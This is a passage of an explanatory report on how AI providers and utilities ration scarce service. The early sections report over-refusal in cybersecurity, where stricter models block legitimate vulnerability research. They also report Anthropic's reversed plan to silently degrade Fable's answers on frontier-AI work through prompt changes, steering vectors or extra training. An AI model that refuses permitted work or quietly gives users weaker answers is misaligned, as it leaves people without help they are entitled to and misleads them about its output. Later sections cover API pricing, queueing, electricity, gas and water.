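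The September figure partly reflects a change of policy. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that false blocks in cybersecurity fell partly because users could now ask the model to find vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. In June, Anthropic had classed requests to find vulnerabilities as ambiguous and blocked them. Allowing them makes the model more useful, but it doesn't mean the classifier has become better at telling attackers from defenders. The total doesn't show how much of the fall came from greater accuracy and how much from the looser policy.

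Anthropic says the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as those in Fable 5.1, although they block less often. The reductions since August are all relative to an earlier version, so they don't show what percentage of sessions now involve a fallback.

### OpenAI's stricter limits on cybersecurity

In November, while Anthropic was loosening its safeguards, OpenAI tightened its own for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The new models were better at attacking software. In an internal test using recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to the news site Infobae. Early tests also found the new models less resistant than GPT-6 Astra to attempts to get around their rules. OpenAI responded by making them refuse more of the riskier requests.

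OpenAI accepts that this blocks some legitimate vulnerability research, and that both models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity tasks. A defender without special approval can therefore get less help after upgrading to a stronger model, and approval for Daybreak Blue doesn't change that.

GPT-6 Astra was stricter than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one cybersecurity evaluation, while Sol refused 59%. The evaluation measured how the models handled inappropriate requests, not how often they refused honest ones, although Fortune warned that Astra might mistake a request to find and repair a flaw for an attack.

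The two companies' changes are consistent with the same reasoning. A wider margin is justified when a model is more capable, because each harmful request that gets through can do more damage, but the margin can be narrower if a more accurate classifier lets fewer of them through at a given margin. Infobae's account suggests that OpenAI made its decision because of capability and weaker resistance to manipulation, while Anthropic says it reduced blocks without weakening its protection.

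### The dispute over hidden degradation

Anthropic notified Fable 5 users when a cybersecurity or biology classifier had sent them to a weaker model, but it originally planned not to notify them when a separate safeguard applied to some work on AI itself. The launch announcement listed the safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and said that users would always be told of a fallback. The safeguard for AI work appeared only in the system card, which is more than 300 pages long.

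This safeguard targeted the development of frontier language models, including the systems that train them and the design of specialised AI chips. Fable would still answer such requests itself, but less effectively. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original passage, which listed three possible methods:

- changing the prompt the model receives
- adding "steering vectors", which shift the model's internal activity while it runs
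- applying a small amount of extra training that alters its behaviour

Anthropic estimated that this limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a technical limit would also restrict customers who ignored them.

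Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced a silent intervention of this kind. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert criticized it in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, calling a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned". He accepted Anthropic's right to use visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, and asked why it didn't use them for AI research too.

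Keeping the safeguard secret creates a problem for many more people than the safeguard affects. If Fable gives a machine learning researcher a poor answer, the researcher can't tell whether the model made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic weakened it. Some critics worried that academics could no longer measure the model's abilities reliably. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes conversations with many friends in AI safety research. Almost none of them could work out whether their projects would trigger the limit, and they were reluctant to use Fable at all.

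Hidden limits also remove a way of correcting mistakes, because users can't report a false block they don't know about. According to the same post, complaints about false blocks made Anthropic's earlier classifiers more precise. The company could also have widened the limit over time, and outsiders could not have distinguished that from a general decline in quality.

Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Lambert thought it had more to do with protecting Anthropic's lead than with safety. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the opposite rule, under which the company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work while everyone else would have access. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that Anthropic also gave a national security reason, saying the restrictions would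 stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips. Safety, national security and commercial advantage could each have motivated the restriction, so we can't tell from the policy alone which mattered most.

Anthropic reversed the hidden part of the policy late on 10 June, the day after the launch. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and API users would get a reason for the refusal. The company apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It revised the system card on 11 June.

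In a statement reproduced by Willison, Anthropic also explained why it had chosen secrecy. People can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives.

This argument has some force, because a safety margin is needed partly because attackers test the boundary, and a boundary they can't see needs less margin. After the change, one commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reported being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine learning paper. That task is some way from building a frontier model, so this was the sort of false block Anthropic had hoped to avoid. The commenter added that the answer was good enough that they wouldn't have noticed the switch if they hadn't been told.

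But the argument covers only the requests that the safeguard changes. Everyone else also has to wonder whether their answers are genuine, and users have to trust an estimate of 0.03% that they cannot check. The same argument would also justify secrecy in cybersecurity and biology, where misuse could be more dangerous and where Anthropic had chosen to tell users from the start.

Making the limit visible left open whether Anthropic should restrict this work at all. Willison wanted the company to drop the whole category. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thought that Anthropic had legitimate reasons, whether competitive or about safety, to stop others from using its models to develop frontier AI, but that hiding the limit had been a serious mistake.

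In version 5.2, Anthropic built some limits on AI research skills into the model itself. During training, it held back gains in skills such as optimising the software that runs on AI chips and improving the design of language models. Help Net Security reports that the model performs about as well as Opus 5.5 in these areas, and that Anthropic found no effect on related abilities such as agentic coding. This kind of limit doesn't depend on a classifier to infer the purpose of a request. But because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, Anthropic can't give a trusted researcher the missing skills by lifting a safeguard.

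## How does payment decide who is served first?

Two customers can ask the same harmless question and get different service because one pays more. Money can buy a stronger model, a larger usage allowance, a faster answer or a place nearer the front of the queue. Customers can also pay less if they agree to wait or to have their requests turned away when the provider is busy.

### What subscribers and developers can buy

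People who subscribe to a chat app mostly buy access to stronger models and higher limits. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists five paid plans that include the model. In October 2026, ChatGPT's Pro, Business and Enterprise plans included GPT-6 Astra with a weekly or monthly cap on messages, according to Yotta Labs (2026). Plus subscribers got it inside two ChatGPT tools, Work and Codex. Extra speed can cost subscribers more. Plan allowances don't cover fast mode in Claude Code, so subscribers pay for it with usage credits, according to Anthropic's *Fast mode*.

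Developers who use the API pay by the token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. They pay one price for the tokens a model reads and a higher price for those it writes. Suppose a company has OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra read 2 million tokens of contracts, one contract at a time, and write 500,000 tokens of notes. At the November 2026 prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the bill depends on how soon the company wants the notes:

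| Service | Price per million tokens (read / written) | Speed | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | $4 / $20 | Within 24 hours | $18 |
| Eight-hour window | $4.80 / $24 | Within 8 hours | $21.60 |
| Two-hour window | $5.60 / $28 | Within 2 hours | $25.20 |
| Standard | $8 / $40 | Ordinary | $36 |
| Fast | $16 / $80 | Up to 2.5 times standard | $72 |
| Ultrafast | $24 / $120 | Faster still | $108 |

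The fastest service costs six times as much as the slowest for the same model. It will cost 12 times as much from 1 March 2027, when OpenAI doubles the ultrafast price.

Anthropic charges the same as OpenAI for its comparable model. Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40 at standard speed, $16 and $80 in fast mode, and, according to CloudZero, $4 and $20 in batch mode. Google charges 75% to 100% more than its standard price for priority service, and half the standard price for work that can wait.

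Money wasn't always enough to get the fastest service. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ultrafast mode, which ran GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 14 times the standard speed. Capacity was limited, and OpenAI's *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* said the company would choose applicants by how well their work suited the service and by availability. By October, any API customer could buy ultrafast processing for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, within rate limits.

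Those limits also depend on payment. OpenAI sorts API customers into three usage tiers, Build, Launch and Grow, and moves them up automatically as their total purchases grow (OpenAI's *Changelog*). Anthropic has used four tiers. A customer who had bought $5 of credit could spend up to $500 a month, and one who had bought $400 could spend up to $200,000. Anthropic's tiers probably helped keep new and unproven accounts from running up large bills or flooding the service. They couldn't rank customers by how much they needed the model, because the top tier cost so little to reach.

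### What happens when demand exceeds capacity

The services differ most when the provider is short of chips. Customers who pay extra usually fall back to ordinary service, while those with a discount may get no answer.

| Service | Price | Speed or reliability | When there isn't enough capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Priority | 75–100% above standard | Seconds | Requests over the customer's limit get standard service at the standard price |
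| OpenAI Fast | Twice standard | Up to 2.5 times standard speed | Some requests may drop to standard speed and price if the customer's traffic rises too quickly |
| Anthropic Priority Tier | Capacity bought for 1 to 12 months | 99.5% uptime target | Requests over the purchased amount get standard service |
| Google Flex | Half of standard | Target of 1 to 15 minutes | The server may refuse requests |
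| OpenAI Flex | Half of standard | Slower than standard | The server refuses the request and OpenAI doesn't charge for it |

If OpenAI refuses a Flex request, the customer can try again later or pay the standard price. OpenAI is winding Flex down and won't add it to new models. In November it began offering the two-hour and eight-hour windows instead, so customers who want a discount increasingly accept a known delay rather than a risk of refusal.

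Customers who pay for faster service don't always get a guaranteed speed. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* promises 99.9% uptime for every model on its list, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it also promises more than 80 tokens a second 99% of the time, but it guarantees no speed for any GPT-6 model. Only customers with Enterprise agreements can get service credits when OpenAI misses a speed guarantee.

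Speed and priority are also separate products. Fast mode on Claude produces text faster once the model has started writing. The Priority Tier put a customer's requests ahead of everyone else's, which made "server overloaded" errors less likely at busy times. According to Anthropic's *Service tiers*, the company no longer sells this tier but honours existing commitments. All other requests at standard speed get best-effort service. OpenAI still sells reserved capacity, called Scale Tier, in bundles of tokens per minute.

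Whether a program should slow down or just wait after an error depends on the cause. Since September 2026, OpenAI has returned error 429 ("slow_down") when a customer's own traffic rises too fast and 503 ("server_is_overloaded") when the model is temporarily overloaded. But 429 can also mean that Flex has no room or that a customer has reached a monthly spending cap they set themselves.

### How a server handles competing requests

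A language model writes one token at a time, and the chips must read the model's weights for each token. One reading can serve many requests, so servers process requests in batches. At each step, every request in the batch gains a token, and when one request finishes, a queued request takes its place. A larger batch serves more people per chip, but each step takes longer, so everyone's text appears more slowly. Providers can sell speed by running smaller batches, which would explain why the faster service costs more. Anthropic describes fast mode as a faster configuration of the same model, with no change in its abilities.

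Memory limits the size of a batch. The server stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new word. Engineers call this store the key-value cache. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, worked out its size for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards:

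2 vectors × 5,120 numbers × 40 layers × 2 bytes ≈ 0.8 megabytes per token

A text of about 2,000 tokens therefore takes up 1.6 gigabytes. The length of an answer isn't known in advance, so a batch that fits in memory at the start may outgrow it.

When that happens, the server has to preempt some requests, which means stopping them to make room for others. vLLM, the software Kwon and colleagues built, stops the most recent arrivals first. It either moves their cache to the computer's ordinary memory or throws it away. If it throws the cache away, the server still has the text, so it can rebuild the cache by processing the question and the partial answer in one pass and then carry on. This is much quicker than writing the partial answer again word by word. The user sees a pause in the middle of an answer. Moving the cache takes time and rebuilding it takes computing power, so the server gets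 less done when it preempts often.

OpenAI's prices are a rough guide to the value of storing processed text. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million tokens for new text but $0.40 for text that OpenAI has already processed and stored. If an agent keeps returning to 100,000 tokens of documents, the customer pays $2 to store them for 12 hours, then 4 cents per use instead of 80.

A provider can apply priority to both the queue and the batch. Mistral AI's *Priority Tier* describes a separate queue whose requests go ahead of standard ones when load is high. Google also prevents traffic from other tiers from preempting priority requests that have already started. In *Gemini API*, the developer asadani ran each of Google's services five times and found that response times varied by 0.42 seconds with Priority, 1.5 seconds with Standard and 2.67 seconds with Flex. Five runs are too few to establish the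 size of the difference, but the order is what a priority queue should produce.

Providers can also get more out of the same chips if they know which requests can wait. Many keep urgent requests and those that can wait on separate machines, so one group of machines may sit partly idle while the other is overloaded. *Niyama* (Goel, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) describes a server that runs both kinds on the same machines. Each application specifies how quickly it needs answers. The server splits long inputs into chunks and makes the chunks larger when the urgent requests have time to spare. If it can't meet every deadline, it delays some requests so that the others finish on time.

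In its developers' tests, Niyama handled 32% more load than separate machines while meeting the same targets. Under extreme load, it cut missed targets to about a tenth. These gains came from using information about deadlines, not prices. A provider could use such a system to delay the customers who paid least, but it could equally delay the work that would suffer least.

### Priority moves the delay to other customers

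A simple queue shows what priority can and can't do. Suppose that one server handles one request at a time and takes one second on average. Requests arrive at random, at an average of 0.9 per second, so the server is busy 90% of the time. The time each request takes also varies at random (it follows an exponential distribution, with many short requests and a few long ones). If the server takes requests in order of arrival, the average wait before service begins is:

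0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 9 seconds

Now let a third of the customers pay for priority. Their requests go ahead of all the standard ones, but don't interrupt a request that has already started. A priority customer who arrives has to wait for two things. One is the request in progress, which takes another 0.9 seconds on average, since the server is busy 90% of the time and a request in progress has one second left on average. The other is any priority requests already waiting. Priority requests arrive at 0.3 per second, so if each waits *P* seconds, there are 0.3*P* of them in the queue, and each takes a second:

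*P* = 0.9 + 0.3*P*, so *P* = 0.9 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.3 seconds

A standard customer has to wait for the request in progress and for everyone already in the queue, and also for any priority customers who arrive later and go in front. If *S* is the standard wait:

*S* = 0.9 + 0.3*P* + 0.6*S* + 0.3*S*, so *S* ≈ 12.9 seconds

One request in three waits 1.3 seconds and the other two wait 12.9 seconds each, so the average wait is still (1.3 + 12.9 + 12.9) ÷ 3 ≈ 9 seconds. Priority customers each wait nearly eight seconds less than they would without priority service, and standard customers, who are twice as numerous, each wait nearly four seconds more.

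The difference would be larger with preemption, where priority requests can also interrupt standard ones. Priority customers would wait about 0.4 seconds and standard customers about 13.3, including time spent paused. The average would remain 9 seconds if interrupted requests resumed without losing work, but it would be higher on a real AI server that has to rebuild the cache.

The benefit also depends on how many other people buy it:

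| Share of requests with priority | Priority wait | Standard wait | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9 seconds | 9 seconds |
| One third | 1.3 seconds | 12.9 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Two thirds | 2.3 seconds | 22.5 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Eight ninths | 4.5 seconds | 45 seconds | 9 seconds |
| All | 9 seconds | – | 9 seconds |

As more customers upgrade, service gets worse for the rest, which gives them a stronger reason to upgrade. If everyone upgrades, they all wait as long as they did at the start but pay more. A provider can prevent this by limiting how much priority it sells. Google's *Priority inference* sets the default limit on priority requests at 0.3 times the standard limit, which would have this effect whether or not Google intended it.

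A priority queue on its own helps the customers who pay for it only by delaying others, so reducing the average wait takes more capacity or less demand at busy times. If the server in the example worked 10% faster, the average wait would fall from 9 seconds to 4.1. If a discount persuaded customers to move a tenth of their requests to a quiet time of night, the average wait for the remaining requests would fall to 4.3 seconds. Batch discounts can therefore help people who never use them.

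Real servers handle many requests at once, so the exact numbers don't apply to them. Serving short requests first can also change the average wait, because more people leave the queue quickly. But paying for priority doesn't make a request shorter, so there is no reason to expect the same benefit from paid priority.

### Does paying more show greater need?

Giving some customers priority can still be worthwhile if it shifts delay from people who would suffer a lot from it to people who would hardly notice. Suppose each second of waiting costs a priority customer 10 cents and a standard customer 1 cent. With a single queue, the total cost of waiting for one priority request and two standard requests is 108 cents. With priority, it is 39 cents, although the average wait is the same.

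A price can put urgent requests first without anybody at the provider having to judge whose work matters. People know more about their own deadlines than an AI company does, but if priority were free, almost everyone would call their request urgent. If priority costs twice as much, a company has a reason to pay for it when a customer is waiting on the line, and to process last year's invoices in an overnight batch. The same reasoning underlies priority service pricing for electricity and the discounts cloud companies give on machines they can take back.

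The weakness of this argument is that willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as urgency. Suppose the third of customers who buy priority are employees of an advertising agency that would lose 1 cent per second, and the rest work for clinics that would lose 10 cents per second but can't afford the upgrade. Priority then raises the total loss from 189 cents to 258. The provider's sales figures would be the same in both cases, with a third of customers buying priority, so the provider can't use them to determine whether its queue is helping the people who need it most.

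How well payment reflects urgency depends on what is for sale. A short API request that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500 costs 3.6 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra at standard speed and 7.2 cents in fast mode. Almost any business could pay the extra 3.6 cents when it was in a hurry, so choosing fast mode is some evidence of urgency. The evidence is weaker when the same premium applies to thousands of requests a day, or when an employee spends the company's money. It is weaker still for a monthly subscription, because people choose it before they know which of their questions will be urgent. Someone with a small income who has one desperate problem a year will probably be on the free plan when it arrives.

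Prices also don't reflect harm to third parties. A charity that runs a crisis line may be unable to pay for the speed its callers need, and the callers can't bid for it themselves. To serve such a charity first, a provider would need other evidence of need and would have to check it, much as it already checks the credentials of security researchers.

Selling priority may also discourage a provider from adding capacity. In the queue above, priority saves a customer 11.6 seconds compared with standard service when the server is 90% busy. If the provider bought enough chips to make the server only 50% busy, everybody would wait about a second and priority would save only 0.6 seconds. Few people would pay double for that. A provider with little competition might therefore earn more by leaving its standard service crowded, although customers who can easily change supplier would limit how crowded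 it could let the service become.

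## How do electricity, gas and water suppliers choose whom to cut off?

An AI company that runs short of chips can make everyone wait a little longer, but an electricity supplier has to match supply and demand from moment to moment. When power stations fail, some customers have to use less within minutes. If too few do so willingly, the grid operator disconnects one district after another in a rolling blackout, regardless of what people there are using the power for. Gas and water suppliers usually have more time, but they also have to decide whom to leave short.

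Suppliers and governments have tried to find better ways to choose than cutting people off at random. Some suppliers pay customers who agree by contract to give up their supply in a shortage. Governments have drawn up lists of essential uses and cut the rest first. In the American West, whoever claimed water earliest gets it first.

### Paying customers to switch off

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility, pays businesses to reduce their use when power is short. Each business names a firm service level, which is the most power it may draw during an interruption. The 2024 terms in PG&E's *Base Interruptible Program* were:

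| | Terms |
|---|---|
| Monthly payment with 30 minutes' notice | $9.50–$10.50 per kilowatt from November to April, $12.50–$13.50 from May to October |
| Monthly payment with 15 minutes' notice | $1.10–$1.30 more per kilowatt |
| Limits | One interruption a day of up to six hours, 10 a month, 180 hours a year |
| Penalty | $6.00 for each kilowatt-hour used above the firm service level |

Suppose a factory draws a steady 2,000 kilowatts and could manage on 500. It agrees to stop using the other 1,500 within 30 minutes whenever PG&E asks, and earns $216,000 a year even if PG&E never asks. If it ignored one six-hour request, it would owe $54,000.

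The factory can leave only during a review each November, so it can't collect the payments through quiet months and then withdraw as a heatwave approaches. PG&E also lets essential customers offer no more than half of their average peak use.

If PG&E used all 180 hours, the factory would earn 80 cents for each kilowatt-hour it gave up. But PG&E has hardly used the programme. *Resolution E-5451* (2026), a draft decision by the California Public Utilities Commission, reports two interruptions since 2023, excluding tests, and the second affected only 35 of the 190 customers. PG&E is mostly paying customers to be ready to cut their use.

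In the draft, the regulator refused PG&E's request to raise the summer payments by 10%. An association of large energy users had supported the increase, arguing that new emergency procedures made interruptions more frequent and less predictable. The regulator replied that the risk seemed to be falling, because the grid operator had declared fewer energy emergencies each year since 2022 and none in 2025. But recent experience is a weak guide to rare events, as American gas customers learned in the 1970s.

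The penalty also lets a customer pay to keep using power. A factory that would lose more than $6 for every kilowatt-hour it went without (its value of lost load) saves money by paying the penalty and continuing to run, and the grid then doesn't get the reduction the factory was paid to make. Southern California Edison's *Schedule TOU-BIP* (2022), a similar tariff, makes this harder. Its 2024 penalties ran from $9.53 to $11.68 per kilowatt-hour, and applicants must first prove that they can reduce their use. A customer that falls short in at least half of a year's interruptions has to take a test. If it fails, it can try again, accept a firm service level that fits its record, or leave the program for at least 12 months.

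### How a menu of reliabilities reveals what supply is worth

These tariffs sort customers roughly into those who can stop and those who can't. *Priority Service* (Chao and Wilson, 1987) sets out a more general scheme, in which the supplier offers a menu of contracts that differ in reliability and price, then serves customers in order of the priority they chose. The supplier doesn't need to know what power is worth to each customer, because customers reveal this by the contract they choose.

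Gérard and Papavasiliou (2021), in *The role of service charges in the application of priority service pricing*, give the customer's calculation. Each option has a reliability *r*, which is the probability of receiving power, a priority charge *p*, which the customer always pays, and a service charge *s*, which the customer pays only when power arrives. A customer who values a unit of power at *v* picks the option with the largest expected benefit:

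*r* × (*v* − *s*) − *p*

Suppose three customers, or three groups of equal size, value a unit of power at 10, 4 and 1. There is enough power for all three with probability 0.90, for only two with probability 0.08 and for only one with probability 0.02. The top-priority option has a reliability of 1.00 because its customer always gets power. The middle option has a reliability of 0.98 because its customer loses power only when there is enough for just one. The lowest option has a reliability of 0.90 because its customer gets power only when there is enough for all three.

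To keep the sums simple, set the service charge to zero. The supplier can charge 0.90 for the lowest option, since a 0.90 chance of something worth 1 is worth 0.90. The middle option adds 0.08 of reliability, which is worth 0.08 × 4 = 0.32 to the middle customer, so it can cost 1.22. The top option adds another 0.02, worth 0.20 to the customer who values power at 10, so it can cost 1.42. Each customer's expected benefit is then:

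| Customer's value | Top option (price 1.42) | Middle option (1.22) | Lowest option (0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | **8.58** | 8.58 | 8.10 |
| 4 | 2.58 | **2.70** | 2.70 |
| 1 | −0.42 | −0.24 | **0** |

The bold figures mark the option meant for each customer, and no customer can do better by choosing another. Where two options tie, a slightly lower price for the intended one would make the customer prefer it.

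The expected value of the power delivered is (1.00 × 10) + (0.98 × 4) + (0.90 × 1) = 14.82. If the supplier cut people off at random, each would have a 0.96 chance of service, and the expected value would be 0.96 × 15 = 14.40. The gain is only 0.42 because shortages are rare in this example. With two units available, priority delivers a value of 14 and random cuts deliver 10 on average. With one unit, the figures are 10 and 5.

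Chao and Wilson also showed that the right prices equal what customers could expect to pay in a spot market, where the price moves with supply. In the example, the spot price is 1 when three units are available, 4 when there are two and 10 when there is only one. A customer who always bought would pay an average of (0.90 × 1) + (0.08 × 4) + (0.02 × 10) = 1.42, which is also the price of the top option. The customer therefore gets the result of a spot market without having to watch prices all day.

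A short menu is nearly as good as a long one. If the supplier merged the top two options and tossed a coin between those customers when there was only one unit, the expected value would be 14.76. Two classes would therefore keep six-sevenths of the gain.

Whether customers gain depends on who keeps the money. Suppose that power costs nothing to produce and that customers pay nothing under random cuts. Random cuts then give the three customers benefits of 9.60, 3.84 and 0.96. The menu gives them 8.58, 2.70 and 0, so all three are worse off. If the supplier refunds the 3.54 it collected equally, 1.18 each, they get 9.76, 3.88 and 1.18, and all three are better off than under random cuts. Chao and Wilson claimed that priority benefits everyone if the supplier pays such a refund. A regulator can require a utility to pay one, but companies that sell priority access to AI keep the revenue.

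The theory relies heavily on the supplier's forecasts. Rau and Youssef (1990) thought the aim of rationing at least cost was sound, but they called it a "theoretical utopia" to know in advance how often, how long and how severely supply will fail. If the chance of full supply in the example were actually 0.70, the third customer would have paid 0.90 for an option worth 0.70. That would be unfair, but the supplier would still cut customers off in the right order.

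A change in what customers need does more damage. Wilson (1989) found in *Efficient and Competitive Rationing* that priority contracts can achieve most of the gains of a spot market if customers' preferences are stable. But a household with electric heating may choose the cheap, low-priority option in mild weather, then value power most during the freeze that causes the shortage. Both the prices and the order in which customers are served would then be wrong.

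One household version lets people choose how reliable the supply to each appliance should be. Green power is cheap and the supplier can interrupt it often, orange power stops only in emergencies, and red power is expensive and never stops. A family could put its car charger on green and its freezer on red, using coloured tags on the plugs. In simulations of a Texan and a Belgian household, Gérard and Papavasiliou found that the scheme is practical only with service charges. Without them, a family that uses a lot of power only for summer air conditioning has to pay for that capacity even when the air conditioning is off.

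### When the US government ranked the uses of gas

*Allocating Electricity*, a February 2026 paper by the law professors Klass and Owen, describes how American gas pipelines began selling interruptible contracts in the 1930s and 1940s to use spare capacity. The buyers were mostly factories and power stations that could switch to another fuel. They paid less than firm customers, whom the pipelines had promised uninterrupted service. Interruptions were so rare that the cheaper contracts were almost as good as firm ones for much of the year.

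Price controls then helped create a shortage. In 1954 the Supreme Court gave the Federal Power Commission control over the prices that gas producers charged interstate pipelines. The commission first tried to set a price for each producer but had finished only ten cases by 1960. It then set ceilings for whole regions, using cost data from the 1950s. Producers had little reason to look for new gas at those prices, and they sold what they had to buyers in their own states, where the ceilings didn't apply.

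In 1970 gas pipeline companies began formally curtailing deliveries, mainly to industrial customers with interruptible contracts, some of whom went without gas for months. By 1972 the companies had no interruptible contracts left to cut and began curtailing deliveries to firm customers on a large scale. Curtailments of firm contracts grew twentyfold between 1970 and 1976.

In Order 431 of 1971, the commission told each pipeline company to submit a plan for sharing out the shortage. Some proposed to cut everyone by the same percentage, while others ranked customers by what they used the gas for. In 1973 the commission made ranking by use the national policy, reasoning that scarce gas sold under contract doesn't necessarily go where the public most needs it. Homes and small businesses had the highest priority, followed by firm industrial and commercial customers, then interruptible customers.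 The largest interruptible customers lost their gas first. A company had to cut off one class completely before reducing supply to the next.

The choice of rule matters a great deal to individual customers. Suppose a pipeline has promised 100 units of gas but has only 60:

| Customer | Promised | Equal percentage cuts | By contract | By use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes (firm) | 40 | 24 | 32 | 40 |
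| Factories (firm) | 35 | 21 | 28 | 20 |
| Factories (interruptible) | 25 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking by use keeps every home warm here, and factories with firm contracts bear more of the shortage than their contracts alone would imply.

The commission's list had a weak factual basis. It put interruptible customers last because it assumed they could burn another fuel or that they supplied less important users. Courts upheld its power to rank uses but repeatedly struck down the way it applied the ranking, because it hadn't checked those assumptions. In 1978, after the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had taken over the job, a federal appeals court found that the regulator lacked the facts to determine whether one plan would protect the high-priority uses.

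Ranking customers could not increase the supply of gas. Congress began to lift the price controls in 1978 and ended them with a law passed in 1989, and federal policy returned to cutting customers off according to their contracts. If a pipeline runs short today, firm customers share the cuts in proportion and interruptible customers get gas according to the price they pay. Firm customers can also resell capacity they don't need, and the pipeline company has to publish these deals. State governments can still put homes and other essential users first in an emergency.

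Klass and Owen conclude that firm contracts, interruptible contracts and resale can together allocate a scarce supply well. The later period is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the nationwide shortages that led the commission to override contracts in the 1970s haven't recurred. Nobody knows whether a government would let contracts decide who went without heat if they did.

### First come, first served in the American West

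Miners in the California Gold Rush developed a simpler rule, called prior appropriation. The person with the oldest right to a river's water takes their full share before anyone with a newer right gets any.

Suppose one farm has had a right to 50 units of water a year since 1880, a second farm to 30 since 1920, and a city to 40 since 1990. In a dry year the river carries 90 units. Older rights are filled first, so the farms take their full 80 and the city gets 10, even if the second farm grows hay and the city needs drinking water. Every western state now lets holders transfer their rights, so the city can pay a farmer to leave a field dry.

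Water rights are ranked by date, so nobody has to decide whether hay matters more than drinking water. Every western state still has rules that can limit a right, such as a requirement that the use be reasonable or beneficial. Prior appropriation also lets newcomers join before there is enough water for everybody, if they accept that they will lose it first. Like holders of older water rights, members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing have an advantage over later applicants, who need new approval for the top tier.

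Insecure rights may encourage suppliers to prepare for shortages. Much of urban Southern California depends on water contracts that let the state deliver less than the full amount, and its suppliers pioneered wastewater recycling, underground storage and desalination. Suppliers in the San Francisco Bay Area have older rights and have done much less of this. San Francisco's own utility gets 97% of its supply from imported surface water. The two regions differ in many other ways, though, and Klass and Owen found no systematic studies of whether junior rights lead to more innovation, so the comparison is only suggestive.

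Colorado enforces the priority of water rights quickly and with little controversy, but some other states enforce it only on certain rivers or hardly at all. Cutting off a large user is difficult even where the law requires it, because a user whose water is worth far more than the cost of lawyers and lobbyists has good reason to fight. The rule also encourages waste, because owners can lose rights they don't use. The people who benefit most are often those whose predecessors had land and power a century ago.

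Trading water rights has corrected less of this than economists hoped. Even in the busiest markets, such as those of California, Texas and Arizona, only 2% to 4% of the water used is traded, and a right that can be sold in theory may go unsold for decades. Canals and pipes run in one direction and connect only some places, and buyers can't easily find out what others have paid. States also review sales before they go through, because a sale can harm people downstream.

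### How power cuts in Texas reduced the supply of gas

In February 2021 a long freeze disabled power stations across Texas and neighbouring states. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) is the official investigation by FERC and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was missing an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation for more than two days, nearly half the highest winter demand it had recorded.

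ERCOT ordered rolling blackouts in the early hours of 15 February to stop the whole grid from collapsing. The blackouts cut 20,000 megawatts at their peak. Together with smaller cuts in neighbouring regions, they were the largest controlled power cuts in US history. Operators struggled to rotate the blackouts between districts. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected with the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

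Utilities in Texas kept lists of critical customers to protect from blackouts. Most of the gas production and processing sites that investigators surveyed weren't on those lists or otherwise protected, according to FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021). The blackouts reduced gas output at these sites, some of which supplied power stations that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, needed. MMUA's *Final Report Released on February Electric Grid Outages*, a summary by an association of Minnesota's municipal utilities, adds that ERCOT hadn't anticipated this.

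A simple sum shows why the loop is dangerous. Suppose the grid is short by *S* megawatts, and that each megawatt of blackouts stops enough gas to shut down another *k* megawatts of generation. The operator then has to cut:

*S* ÷ (1 − *k*)

If the shortage is 10,000 megawatts and there is no link to gas, the operator cuts 10,000 megawatts. It has to cut about 11,100 if *k* is 0.1 and about 14,300 if *k* is 0.3.

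Nobody knows the real value of *k* for Texas. The weather was cutting off power to gas sites at the same time as the blackouts were, and investigators couldn't separate the two causes because many of the sites weren't on any list. Cold had begun to reduce gas production several days before the first blackout, so the blackouts made the shortage worse but didn't start it.

A priority list fails when it misses dependencies between customers. For example, a list might class a hospital as critical and a gas processing plant as an ordinary industrial customer. But if the hospital's electricity comes from a power station that burns gas from that plant, cutting off the plant can eventually cut off the hospital too.

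The other methods have the same weakness. A gas company choosing from Chao and Wilson's menu would consider the sales it would lose in a blackout, but would have no reason to count the homes left without heat, so it might reasonably choose a cheaper, less reliable option. Under a seniority rule, its priority would depend on when it first connected. The electricity supplier can correct for this only by finding out, before a shortage, what its customers' customers rely on.

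### Data centres that accept interruption to get connected

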